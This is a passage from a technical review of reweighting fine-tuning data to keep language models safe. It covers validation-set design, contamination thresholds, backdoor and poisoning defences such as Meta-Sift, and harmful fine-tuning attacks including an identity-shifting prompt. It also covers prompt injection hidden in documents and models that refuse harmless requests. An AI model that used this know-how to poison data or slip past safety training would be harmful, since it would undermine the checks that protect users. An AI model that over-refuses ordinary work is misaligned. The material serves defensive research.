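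In SafeTulu, by contrast, a small Qwen model's ranking of the training data improved the safety of Llama and Olmo. Reddy and colleagues suggest that general unsafe answers provide a signal that transfers better between models than the indirect link between a narrow dataset and broad misbehaviour. A developer who reuses another model's scores should therefore check them by retraining the model that will use the data.

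### Averaging example scores into source weights

A developer who wants source weights can average the scores of the $n_k$ examples in each source. If $s_i$ is the harm score of example *i*, the source's score and new weight are

$$S_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} s_i, \qquad p_k = \frac{p_k^{0}\, e^{-S_k/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{0}\, e^{-S_j/\tau}}$$

where $p_k^{0}$ is the original weight and τ controls how strongly the scores change it. With τ at 0.1, two sources that start with equal weights and have average scores of 0.05 and −0.05 would end with weights of 0.27 and 0.73.

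If the scores are dot products of gradients, this average is the source's gradient alignment. This isn't true of cosine similarity, because it ignores the length of each gradient. An example that would hardly change the model therefore counts as much as one that would change it a lot.

Estimating a source's average score also requires scoring only a sample of its examples. If the scores within a source have a standard deviation of 0.1, a random sample of 1,000 examples estimates the average with a standard error of about 0.003, however large the source is.

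The average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Suppose every example in one source of 1,000 scores 0.05, while in another source 950 examples score 0 and 50 score 1. Both sources average 0.05, so they get the same treatment. But removing the 50 harmful examples would bring the second source's average to zero, while removing any 50 from the first would leave its average at 0.05. The career-advice results show that such differences can matter even within a dataset where every example is bad.

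The filter used to create SafeTulu removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix. This raised NuminaMath's share of the dataset by 15% and cut the shares of the two safety sources by about a quarter. A developer could instead weight the sources in the original Tulu 3 to match these shares, without removing any particular example. The model would then see less safety data, chosen at random, and could easily become less safe. Comparing a model trained on this mixture with one trained on SafeTulu would measure how much of the benefit depends on choosing examples within each source.

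## What the validation set must represent

Every method so far gives more weight to training data that improves the model's fit to a small validation set of trusted examples. If none of those examples tests a behaviour, the weights don't account for it, and fine-tuning can damage it even as the validation loss falls.

The training data can't show what the reweighting should aim for. Ren and colleagues point out that a high training loss can mean that an example is mislabeled or belongs to a rare class. A developer cleaning up noisy labels should lower the example's weight, but one correcting a class imbalance should raise it. They conclude that the problem is ill-defined until the developer says what good performance means. The developer does this by choosing the validation examples.

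### Shares of the validation loss

Divide the validation set into strata, groups of examples that each test one kind of behaviour. If stratum *s* makes up a share $r_s$ of the set and has average loss $L_s$, then

$$L_{\text{val}} = \sum_s r_s L_s, \qquad a_k = \sum_s r_s\, a_{k,s}$$

where $a_{k,s}$ is the gradient alignment of source *k* with stratum *s*. A missing stratum has a share of zero, and a very small one has almost as little influence. Suppose a source has an alignment of 0.1 with English refusals, which make up 99% of the set, and −2 with Swahili refusals, which make up the other 1%. Its overall alignment is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.079, so it counts as helpful even though it does serious damage to refusals in Swahili. With equal shares, the alignment would be −0.95. The shares express how much the developer cares about each behaviour, and they needn't match how often users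 ask for it.

One aspect of trustworthiness is a poor stand-in for another. Paramkusham measured refusals and TruthfulQA accuracy. After training on financial data, Llama 3.2 1B's TruthfulQA score rose from 0.434 to 0.456, but its attack success rate rose too, from 0.085 to 0.112. In Gemma-2 2B, healthcare training made both measures worse. A developer who validated only on factual questions would have seen a warning sign for Gemma but not for Llama, whose loss of safety was small.

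The training data also limit what reweighting can achieve. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024), in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, describe the validation set as a target for generalisation. Their theory relies on reweighting being able to turn one distribution into another only if the first already includes everything in the second. If no training source contains anything like Swahili refusals, adding them to the validation set therefore can't teach the model to refuse in Swahili, though it can still reduce the weight of a source that damages such refusals.

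### Harmful requests and the forms they take

The validation set should cover different types of safe response as well as different types of harm, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The model should refuse a request for malware but support someone who is considering suicide, and a set that contains only short refusals would not measure whether it still gives that support.

Users can also make the same harmful request in different languages. A validation set in English measures refusals only in English, and a data source that preserves those may still weaken refusals in Korean.

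The validation set should include long conversations because an attacker can approach a harmful subject gradually. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, more than a third of such attacks worked even on models trained on filtered data. A set of single questions can't measure whether the model refuses in later turns.

A model that can use tools can cause harm without writing anything objectionable, for instance by deleting files or sending a private document to the wrong person. Each trusted example for such a model has to include the available tools, the results they have returned and the safe next action, which may be to stop and ask the user. Some examples should hide a malicious instruction in a web page or document that the model reads.

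The number of combinations of these features grows quickly. Ten types of harm, five languages, three conversation lengths and the presence or absence of tools give 300 combinations, or 3,000 examples at ten each. A developer can instead require that every pair of features appears together somewhere, such as fraud with Korean, or Korean with long conversations. Fifty well-chosen combinations are enough for this, or 500 examples. However, this smaller set may not reveal a problem that occurs only when three features are combined, such as fraud in long Korean conversations.

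### Requests the model should answer

A model that refuses everything would do very well on a validation set of refusals. Hu and colleagues used a safe set of this kind, and their model refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts in XSTest. SEAL's validation sets, by contrast, consisted of ordinary instructions and hardly tested refusals.

Adding examples of the useful task only partly solves the problem. A model can label film reviews perfectly and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, because no film review looks like a dangerous request. The validation set also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, each paired with a good answer.

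Validation examples can be written in pairs. For example, one user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and another asks how to gas a neighbour with them. The model should answer the first and refuse the second. A source that teaches the model to refuse anything mentioning toxic gas might have an alignment of 0.6 with the refusal and −0.6 with the helpful answer, which average to zero. If the validation set contained only the refusal, the source would gain weight.

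### Why a low loss does not guarantee a safe answer

The validation loss measures how well the model predicts particular reference answers, but when deployed, the model writes its own answers and could refuse in thousands of different ways.

Two models are tested on a reference refusal of 50 tokens. Model A gives the first token a probability of 0.4 and each later token 0.98, given the reference tokens before it. Its average loss per token is 0.04. Model B gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each later token 0.7, so its average loss is 0.41. Model B's loss is about ten times higher, but it might refuse every time in other words, while model A starts differently in 60% of its answers and might comply in all of those. If model A starts with "Sure, here is how", the high probabilities it gave the later tokens no longer apply, because they assume that the answer began like the reference.

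A reference answer also contains details unrelated to safety. Kowal and colleagues studied a misaligned model's answer that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. When they used ordinary influence functions to trace the answer back to the training data, the leading themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they instead traced the "evil" direction in the model's internal state, the themes included slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality. Similarly, if a validation set has one refusal per prompt, all in the same style, reweighting could favor training data that matches the style.

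In practice, a lower loss does not always mean safer behaviour. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-70B, the mixture with the lowest perplexity on safety data had the worst safety score. Paramkusham found that repeating ordinary fine-tuning with a new random seed hardly changed the loss on the specialist data (the standard deviation was below 0.002 in most cases), but attack success rates differed by as much as 0.08 between seeds. This is not direct evidence about a safety loss, because Paramkusham measured the loss on the task, but it shows that two runs can look identical on the developer's main training measure and differ in safety.

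A developer can make the validation loss better reflect the model's actual safety by writing several safe answers to each prompt and reporting the loss on the first few tokens separately. The developer can also pair each refusal with a compliant answer and compare their losses to see which has the higher probability under the model. It is still necessary to have the model generate answers and to judge them. Because a judge's verdict has no simple gradient, it is practical to use the loss to set the data weights and the judged answers to choose between finished runs.

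### Easy and difficult examples

A safety-trained model may already predict the trusted refusals so well that they provide little gradient. Jain and colleagues studied a similar problem in image classification. They trained an ordinary classifier and computed a margin for each image, the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one. They then moved images with high margins, images with low margins, or randomly chosen images into the validation set and learned weights for the rest.

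Across the datasets tested, accuracy was lowest with easy validation images, higher with random ones and highest with hard ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, choosing hard images raised accuracy by only about one percentage point over ordinary training.

For safety, a difficult example might be a harmful request that the model is almost as likely to comply with as to refuse. Such requests should give a useful signal from the first step. But the validation set should keep some easy examples, because harmful fine-tuning can destroy even a model's most reliable refusals. Difficult examples also need more careful checking, since a low margin is sometimes a sign that the label is wrong.

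### How many examples are enough

If a behaviour makes up a fraction *q* of cases, the probability that a random sample of *n* examples misses it entirely is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a behaviour makes up 1% of cases, a random validation set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of including no examples of it, and a set of 500 has a 0.7% chance. The chance of missing at least one behaviour grows with the number of behaviours. With 20 behaviours at 1% each, a random set of 100 would miss about seven on average, and a set of 500 would still have a 12% chance of missing at least one.

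The validation set needs enough examples of each behaviour to cover it well. If requests for help with fraud make up 1% of the data, a random sample of 500 would contain about five, which is too few to represent the many ways people might ask. Sampling each behaviour separately lets the developer decide how many examples of it to include.

If a model fails on a fraction *f* of requests, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is $(1-f)^n$. With *f* at 1% and 300 tests, that probability is 0.049. A model that passes all 300 tests could therefore have a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. On a service that receives a million harmful requests, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 unsafe answers.

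If a model passes all *n* prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so the limit is much looser for small groups. If 300 prompts consist of 30 from each of ten categories, a perfect score in one category is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% there. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, and 30 requests reworded ten times each are closer to 30 tests than to 300. It doesn't apply to prompts that were used to set the data weights, because the developer has already selected a model that does well on them.

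### Why example weights overfit more easily

A small validation set has accidental features, such as a phrase that recurs often or an unusual number of questions about chemistry. A single training example can gain weight just because it shares one of these features. A source contains thousands of examples, so most of these coincidences average out across it.

The number of possible weightings matters too. Suppose a developer tries *M* weightings that are all equally good and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. Some of them will look better than they are by chance. If the loss varies between validation examples with a standard deviation of σ, a standard bound on the expected error from picking the luckiest is

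$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}$$

Weighting three sources in steps of 10% allows 66 mixtures. Keeping or dropping each of 1,000 examples allows $2^{1000}$ selections, which makes the bound about 13 times larger. The validation set would have to be about 165 times larger to return the bound to its earlier size. In practice the difference is smaller, since many selections produce nearly the same model and no method tries them all.

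Source weights can still overfit, and they don't correct for gaps in the validation set's coverage. If the whole validation set is in English, adding more English examples will make the weights more stable but no better for Korean.

A small validation set can make reweighting slightly worse than ordinary training, even when the training data is clean. Ren and colleagues found this when they tested their method on correctly labeled photographs. They attribute the result to the validation set, which was only a sample of the training data and had biases of its own.

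### The Bayesian Data Scheduler with smaller safe sets

Given these calculations, the scheduler did surprisingly well with few safe examples. Hu and colleagues varied the safe set from 100 to 1,500 examples and fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The scheduler's harmful score was 1.7 with 100 safe examples, 1.2 with 1,000 and 1.3 with 1,500, and its task accuracy stayed between 93.5% and 94%. The harmful score of Booster, which also uses a safe set, rose from 8.1 with 1,500 safe examples to 62.2 with 100.

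The safe set also doesn't seem to need to grow with the uploaded dataset. With 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 3,000 of them harmful, the scheduler's harmful score was 1.3.

Overfitting may be less of a problem for the scheduler because it weights examples by their own loss instead of searching for the weights that minimize validation loss. The result may not hold for methods that differentiate the validation loss with respect to thousands of weights.

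The test also couldn't detect the loss of a rare behaviour. If one type of harm made up 1% of the 1,000 test prompts, answering all ten of those prompts unsafely would add only one point to a model's score. A model that scored 1.7 could therefore have answered every prompt of that type unsafely.

### Unfamiliar attacks and the shared origin of the data

Hu and colleagues also attacked the scheduler with harmful data from outside BeaverTails. RealToxicityPrompts contains text that tends to make a model produce toxic continuations, and AdvBench contains harmful instructions. In a third attack, they added an identity-shifting prompt, modelled on Qi and colleagues' obedient agent, to every fine-tuning example. The table shows harmful scores.

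| Attack | Harmful ratio | Booster | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.1 | 26.8 | 1.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.3 | 28.4 | 1.9 |
| AdvBench | 0.1 | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| AdvBench | 0.3 | 19.5 | 0.9 |
| Identity-shifting prompt | 0.1 | 16.2 | 1.6 |
| Identity-shifting prompt | 0.8 | 77.4 | 1.7 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that harmful examples from different sources tend to have high loss under a model that has learned to refuse. Their results support this, at least for the easy task of labelling film reviews, where harmful answers look nothing like useful ones.

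But the attacks changed only the training data. The paper describes no new test prompts for them, and its standard prompts come from BeaverTails, as do the safe set, the harmful examples in the main experiments and the moderation model that judges the answers. The experiments therefore test whether a model trained on BeaverTails refusals refuses BeaverTails requests. A low score shows that unfamiliar harmful data didn't undo those refusals, but not whether the model would refuse requests unlike any in the safe set, including the kinds used in the attack. Hu and colleagues also don't say whether they put the identity-shifting prompt before the test requests, which would have been a harder test.

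XSTest provides the paper's one clear result on unsafe prompts from another source. GPT-4 classed 11% of the model's answers to these prompts as full compliance, well above the harmful scores in the table, but the two measures aren't equivalent. One "compliant" answer responds to a racist question about immigrants on aeroplanes by saying that they should be allowed to sit with everyone else, which is a good reply. The true rate of unsafe answers is therefore probably below 11%.

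A more informative experiment would leave several types of harm out of the safe set, include them in the harmful training data, and test the model on those types alone. Running it with and without example weights would show whether any protection comes from the weights or from training on the other refusals.

### When training data look unlike the reference set

Kowal and colleagues measured traits such as "evil" with open-ended questions, and their results provide some evidence on how different methods perform when the data is further from the questions. Their datasets of extreme opinions and wrong medical advice were fairly close to the questions, while their dataset of mistaken maths was much further away.

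The scores based on internal states beat ordinary influence functions on the closer datasets but were much less reliable on the maths data. The score that needs the least compute, which only measures how strongly an example activates the trait's direction, sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples. Subtracting the activation for the model's own answer helped in some of these cases, but the resulting score was still less reliable than influence functions or Concept Influence, which both use gradients.

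The score that takes the least compute may have missed wrong sums because they don't look evil, while gradients can pick up the indirect effect of training on them. Another possible explanation is that the low-compute scores use the model before fine-tuning, while the influence functions use the fine-tuned model, which has already learned the bad behaviour. Kowal and colleagues say that separating these two effects will take further work.

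On OpenAssistant, by contrast, the score that takes the least compute gave the best results overall. Those conversations are ordinary assistant chats, and 2–3% of them are toxic, so harmful examples may have been easier to recognise. A developer who scores data by the model's internal states should therefore include reference examples from the same domain as the training data. For a maths dataset, that would mean trusted maths solutions as well as refusals. Gradient-based scores seem to depend less on such examples, but they take much longer to compute.

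### Building the set

A developer could put these points together as follows:

1. List the behaviours to preserve, including the harmless requests that the model should keep answering. Mark the languages, conversation lengths and tools that the finished model will have to handle.
2. Before collecting any examples, set aside some types of harm, and perhaps a language, for testing only.
3. Choose a number of examples for each remaining stratum. Rare but serious harms should get more than their natural share.
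4. Write or collect the prompts, mixing difficult cases with easy ones and pairing harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Give each prompt several good answers.
5. Build a separate test set that covers every stratum, plus the types of harm and the language set aside in step 2.
6. Fine-tune the model, let it answer the test prompts, and report unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals for each stratum.

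The label on a public dataset is no substitute for reading its examples in step 4, as Paramkusham's results with HH-RLHF showed.

The test set can be larger than the validation set because it needs only prompts and a judge, not reference answers. With 100 prompts per stratum, a perfect score would put the upper bound on the failure rate there at about 3%. If the model does well on the familiar types of harm but badly on those set aside, the weights have preserved refusals only on particular topics.

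To detect over-refusal, the developer should run the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmless prompts and count those that only the fine-tuned model refuses. Without that comparison, the developer can't tell whether fine-tuning caused the refusals. If refusals have risen, the usual remedy is to give harmless requests a larger share of the validation loss and repeat the fine-tuning. The developer can also move the wrongly refused prompts into the validation set, but then the test set needs new prompts to replace them.

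## Keeping the validation set free of contamination

A validation set that covers every behaviour the developer cares about can still produce bad weights if it is contaminated. Unsafe or mislabelled answers change which sources the method favours, and examples shared with a training source make that source look more helpful than it is. Examples shared with the final safety test needn't affect the weights, but they make the finished model look safer than it is.

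### Overlap with the training data or the test

Suppose a source contains copies of the validation examples. The average gradient of the copies is the validation gradient, so their gradient alignment is the squared length of that gradient and can't be negative. If the copies have an alignment of 2.4 and the rest of the source has an alignment of −0.6, the source's overall alignment is positive once copies make up more than 20% of it, so a source that is nearly 80% harmful would count as helpful. Weights for individual examples are less vulnerable, because they can rise for the copies and still fall for the harmful examples.

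An attacker who had seen the validation set could plant such copies deliberately. A developer can accidentally cause a similar problem by drawing the validation set from one of the training sources. Putting all the weight on that source is then optimal, whatever its quality, according to Fan and colleagues' result on matching mixtures. A model that has trained on exact copies may also predict the validation answers from memory, so a low validation loss is weak evidence of how it handles new requests.

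Overlap between the validation and test sets makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose 30% of the test prompts also appear in the validation set, and the fine-tuned model answers 1% of those prompts unsafely but 10% of new ones. The failure rate on the test would be 7.3%, below the 10% rate on new prompts.

### How bad answers reverse a weight

Let *c* be the fraction of the validation set that has unsafe answers. A source's alignment is then

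$$a = (1-c)\,a_{\text{clean}} + c\,a_{\text{bad}}$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{bad}}$ are its average alignments with the safe and unsafe validation examples. A harmful source might have an alignment of −0.6 with the safe ones. Its alignment with the unsafe ones is positive, because training on harmful answers makes similar answers more likely. The table shows its overall alignment for two values of $a_{\text{bad}}$.

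| Contaminated fraction | Overall alignment if $a_{\text{bad}}$ = 1.8 | Overall alignment if $a_{\text{bad}}$ = 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 5% | −0.48 | −0.30 |
| 10% | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The sign changes at 25% in one case and at 10% in the other. In general, if the source's alignment with unsafe examples is *r* times as large as its alignment with safe ones, ignoring the sign, the threshold is

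$$c^* = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

Contamination below the threshold also does damage. When $a_{\text{bad}}$ is 1.8, a validation set with 10% unsafe answers loses 40% of its signal against the harmful source.

Unsafe answers in the validation set also lower the alignment of good sources. If a source of refusals has an alignment of 0.9 with the safe examples and −2.7 with the unsafe ones, its overall alignment is also zero when 25% of the validation set is unsafe. The method then can't distinguish it from the harmful source, and with more contamination it gives the harmful one more weight.

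### Why an unsafe answer can outweigh many refusals

A safety-trained model gives most refusals a high probability and most compliant answers a low one. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to a token's logit (the model's raw score for that token) has size $1-p$, where *p* is the token's probability. If the first token has a probability of 0.98 in a refusal and 0.01 in a compliant answer, the gradient has size 0.02 for the refusal and 0.99 for the compliant answer, which is about 50 times as large. If the alignments differ by the same factor, the threshold would be about 2%, or 20 unsafe answers in a validation set of 1,000. The real ratio also depends on the later tokens and on the directions of the gradients, so a developer would have to measure it.

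The theory of Zhang, Holtz and colleagues suggests that the share of wrong validation labels needed to reverse the weights can fall during training. In their two-class model, each validation example affects the weights in proportion to the model's error on it. Every error starts at 1, so wrong labels would need a majority to reverse the weights. If the model later predicts 0.9 for an example whose true label is +1, the error is 0.1 when the validation label is correct and 1.9 when it is wrongly −1. The wrong label then has 19 times the influence, and the threshold is 5%. A safety-trained model is already in this position when fine-tuning begins. The theorem assumes a clean validation set, and the paper lists the effect of the set's quality as not fully understood.

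A different validation loss can limit the damage. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, consider losses that always add up to the same constant over all *K* possible labels. Mean absolute error, which equals $2(1-p)$ for a label with probability *p*, is one of these. Suppose random noise replaces a fraction η of the validation labels with labels drawn evenly from all the classes. The expected gradient is then

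$$(1-\eta)\,\nabla L_{\text{true}} + \frac{\eta}{K}\,\nabla \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k = (1-\eta)\,\nabla L_{\text{true}}$$

The sum is constant, so its gradient is zero, and the noise shrinks the validation gradient without changing its direction. Ghosh and Lan report that, on standard image datasets, this loss with noisy validation labels did about as well as an existing method with clean labels.

The theorem covers only evenly spread noise, whereas unsafe answers all push towards compliance and don't cancel out. Mean absolute error might still help, because the size of its gradient with respect to the token's logit is $2p(1-p)$, or about 0.04 for the refusal token above and 0.02 for the compliant one. The unsafe answer then has half the influence of the refusal instead of 50 times as much. But a correct refusal that the model has come to find very unlikely also has almost no influence, and that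 is when the developer most needs the signal.

### Contaminated base sets in image classification

The most systematic tests of contamination come from image classification. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences against poisoned training data that rely on a small clean "base set" by putting bad examples into that set. Four of the defences deal with backdoors, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images so that the model later assigns any image with that pattern to a class the attacker chose. The fifth, Meta-Weight-Net, reweights examples with a small network that learns from the base set how to turn an example's loss into a weight.

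| Defence | Measure (%) | Bad examples added | Clean base set | Contaminated base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95 | 3.11 |
| MNTD | AUC for spotting poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92 | 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83 | 62.67 |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58 | 81.82 |
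| Meta-Weight-Net | Test accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.18 | 81.84 |

According to the abstract, performance collapses with less than 1% bad examples, but the reweighting method held up much better than that. With a fifth of its base set mislabelled, it lost about nine points of accuracy and still scored 12 points higher than training without a defence. This is somewhat reassuring for reweighting in general, but less so for safety, because the wrong labels in this test were random and could partly cancel each other out.

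### How Meta-Sift finds a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues' remedy, Meta-Sift, looks for a clean base set in the contaminated data. It assumes that bad examples are a minority and that they differ enough from good ones that a model trained only on good data would predict them poorly. It therefore looks for the split that gives a model trained on one part of the dataset the highest loss on the other.

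Meta-Sift can't try every split, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it belongs in the training part. A network with 100 hidden nodes computes this weight from the example's loss. Meta-Sift trains a classifier on all the data for one pass, then updates the classifier and the weighting network together in a second pass, using the same kind of trial step as Ren and colleagues. It repeats this with several random seeds, and each trained pair then scores a randomly cropped, rotated or blurred copy of the data. The examples with the highest average weight in each class become the base set.

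On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poison among them under all 12 attacks tested, in about 500 seconds of computing. The result held when 40% of the data in the affected classes were bad. Defences worked about as well with the selected images as with a known clean set. With I-BAU, for example, one backdoor attack succeeded 10.7% of the time using the selected images, 12.6% using clean data and 96.6% using a random sample of the contaminated data. However, Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, and its selections become less pure as they get larger.

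At 50% poison, the main assumption fails, and the selected images contained between 24% and 63% as much poison as a random selection. Zeng and colleagues also tried two attacks by someone who knows the method. One altered the poisoned images to have a low loss under a model trained on clean data, and the other altered them to get high weights from Meta-Sift's own networks. Neither got a poisoned image into the selected 1,000. But the alterations cut the success rate of one of the three underlying attacks from 100% to below 10%, so this was a weak test. The researchers say designing a practical attack on Meta-Sift is an open question.

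Meta-Sift may not suit safety data as well as it suits photographs. Most of a customer's upload is task data, so the examples it selects as cleanest would be typical task examples, with few or no refusals. A developer could apply the method to a collection of candidate refusals instead, but it might discard good refusals that are unlike the rest, such as a handful in Swahili.

### Building a substitute from the training data

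*Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data* removes the need for a trusted set altogether. Zhang and Pfister (2021) keep a "dictionary" of training examples that serves as the validation set, and choose it again after every pass through the data. For each example *x* they compute

$$L(x;\theta) - L(x;\theta')$$

where θ′ is the model after a trial step. They smooth this score over time and keep the examples with the highest values. An example scores highly if the model predicts it badly at first but quickly improves. Examples that the model already predicts well score low, and so do those that it struggles to learn. The rationale is that an image classifier usually learns correctly labelled images before it memorises mislabelled ones.

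The method also calculates the alignments from the network's last layer alone, which cut the extra training time to 47–87%, compared with 319–443% for Ren and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, the new method reached 93.7% accuracy with no clean data, while theirs reached 86.9% with a clean set. Much of that gain came from additions such as relabelling suspect images. Without them, and with a large enough dictionary, the two methods performed about equally well.

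The weakness is that the model learning from the contaminated data also decides which of those data to trust. Zhang and Pfister found that when 80% of the labels were wrong, more mislabelled images entered the dictionary, and accuracy fell as the dictionary became less pure. On CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped from 74.2% at 40% noise to 46.7% at 80%.

For safety, the method could fail with far less contamination, because models learn harmful examples easily, as Qi and colleagues showed with their ten-example attack. In a safety-trained model, the trial step might lower the loss on a compliant answer from 2.0 to 1.6, but the loss on a refusal only from 0.10 to 0.09. The compliant answer would then score 40 times higher, so the dictionary could fill with harmful examples and raise the weights of similar ones. A substitute set drawn from the training data therefore can't replace refusals that someone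 has checked.

### Contamination tests on language models

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that deliberately put unsafe answers into a language model's safe set and measured the effect on the data weights. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) is related, but it contaminates the training data rather than the safe set. It corrupts 12,000 filtered instructions in four ways, one of which replaces the answers with false ones written by another model. It then mixes clean and corrupted examples in different proportions to find where the models' behaviour breaks down.

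The missing experiment would be simple to run. A researcher could take a safe set of 1,000 refusals, replace 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of them with compliant answers, learn the weights each time, and measure the harmful score of a model trained on the weighted data alone. Leaving the safe set out of training would isolate the effect of the weights. The Bayesian Data Scheduler also trains on its safe set, so a bad answer there would do harm both through the weights and as a training example. Until someone runs this test, the thresholds above are illustrations, and developers can't know how much contamination is tolerable.

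### Provenance and access

The first step is to record where each prompt and answer came from: the dataset and its version, the person or model that wrote the answer, and anyone who edited it. This record doesn't show whether an answer is safe, but it lets a developer who finds one bad answer look at everything else from the same contributor.

The version and format of a dataset matter because examples may be repeated. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), one public safety dataset, apparently BeaverTails, lists each question-and-answer pair three times, once for each annotator's label. If a developer moved a random tenth of such rows into a validation set, 99% of the moved rows would still have a copy in the remaining data. The developer should therefore split the data by question. Repetition may also make a dataset look larger than it is. *Alleviating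 the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) kept 9,795 of the 333,963 pairs it took from BeaverTails after removing the harmless pairs and the duplicates.

It is hard to draw the validation set and the test from different sources because researchers reuse the same few datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that developers and popular benchmarks use only a small fraction of them. If one team chose a validation set and another independently chose a test, they could easily pick the same dataset.

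Separate access means that people who supply training data can't read or edit the validation set, and people who build the validation set can't see the test set. *DataShield* is a small example. Its 100 safe and 100 unsafe reference answers, five pairs from each of 20 categories of harm, don't appear in the fine-tuning or evaluation data, and it uses another 110 harmless instructions only to choose which layers to examine. Even with these rules, a customer who uploads many slightly different datasets and sees the resulting weights or models can work out what the hidden set rewards.

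### Exact and near duplicates

Software can find exact duplicates by comparing texts after standardising their capitals, spaces and punctuation. Punctuation is important because differences as small as curly apostrophes can cause errors, as they did in Paramkusham's refusal counter. For near duplicates, a common measure is the number of three-word sequences that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. "How can I make a fake passport at home" and "How can I make a fake passport at work" score 0.75. "What is the easiest way to forge travel documents" scores zero against both, although the request is nearly the same. Comparing a language model's internal representations of the texts can catch such paraphrases, but it may also match two requests that only share a subject.

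*HARC* (2026) reports such a check between safety training data and attack benchmarks. One of its training datasets covers the same topics as the benchmarks and contains none of their exact prompts, though it could still contain paraphrases of them.

The developer can keep all versions of a request in the same set, whether validation or test. Filtering out everything similar between the two sets would remove too much, because both should cover topics such as fraud. A strict filter would also remove the pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts recommended in the previous section.

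Some overlap can't be seen directly because the model's original training data are secret. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tested for it with Min-K% Prob, which uses the probabilities of the tokens in a text that the model rates least likely. If even these tokens are fairly likely, the model may have been trained on the text. The test suggested that Llama-2-7B-Chat had probably not been trained on the study's fine-tuning data. Such results are only estimates, and a model could assign high probabilities to a formulaic refusal that was never in its training data.

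### Independent review

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) argues that label errors in evaluation data do at least as much harm as those in training data, and finds that large language models can identify them with high precision. A developer could have such a model flag suspicious answers for people to check. The model that flags answers should be different from the one about to be fine-tuned, because otherwise it would have the same blind spots.

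Human reviewers also miss poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each person 1,000 images, a tenth of which were poisoned. The reviewers caught 91.7% of the images with wrong labels, so removing those they caught would leave a set that is still about 1% poisoned. They missed more than 86% of the images that the attacker had altered slightly but left correctly labelled. An openly harmful answer is probably as easy to spot as a wrong label, but a small flaw in code may be as hard to see as an altered image.

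Using several reviewers helps only if the developer combines their verdicts sensibly. Suppose three reviewers each pass 10% of unsafe answers, independently of one another. Accepting any answer that at least one of them called safe would admit 27% of the unsafe answers. A majority vote would admit 2.8%, and requiring all three to agree would admit 0.1%. But if each reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of safe answers, requiring unanimity would discard 27% of the safe ones. In practice, reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote or a unanimity rule would admit more unsafe answers than calculated here.

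### Leaving out one group at a time

A developer who has recorded the origin of each example can compute the weights again with one contributor's examples left out, then another's. If group *g* makes up a share $r_g$ of the validation set and a source has an alignment of $a_g$ with it, the alignment without that group is

$$a_{-g} = \frac{a - r_g a_g}{1-r_g}$$

Suppose one contributor supplied 20% of the validation set, all of it unsafe, and the harmful source has an alignment of 5.4 with those examples and −0.6 with the rest. Its overall alignment is then 0.60. Leaving out the bad contributor's examples lowers this to −0.60, while leaving out any part of the clean data raises it. For one-step methods, recomputing the alignment without each group takes almost no extra computation, because the developer already has the gradients. Methods such as ScaleBiO would need a new run for each group.

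A large change shows that a group is influential, but not necessarily bad. A contributor who supplied all the Swahili refusals could cause the same reversal, because those examples reveal a source that damages the model's refusals in Swahili. The developer should read the group's examples before deleting any. The check also fails when the bad answers are spread evenly, since every group then has the same share of them.

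### A sealed test set

The last safeguard is a test set that someone else holds and runs only after the developer has fixed the weights and chosen the final model. Without it, the developer can overfit to the validation prompts by choosing the model that scores best on them, even if none of the prompts are in the training data. Suppose 20 fine-tuned models each have a true failure rate of 5%, and the developer measures all of them on the same 300 prompts. If the measurement errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to fail on only about 2.6% of the prompts.

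A sealed test can show that a contaminated validation set has produced an unsafe model, but not which validation examples caused the problem. The test also has to come from a different source than the validation set. If both come from the same dataset, as they did with BeaverTails in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the test will not reveal mistakes that the two share.
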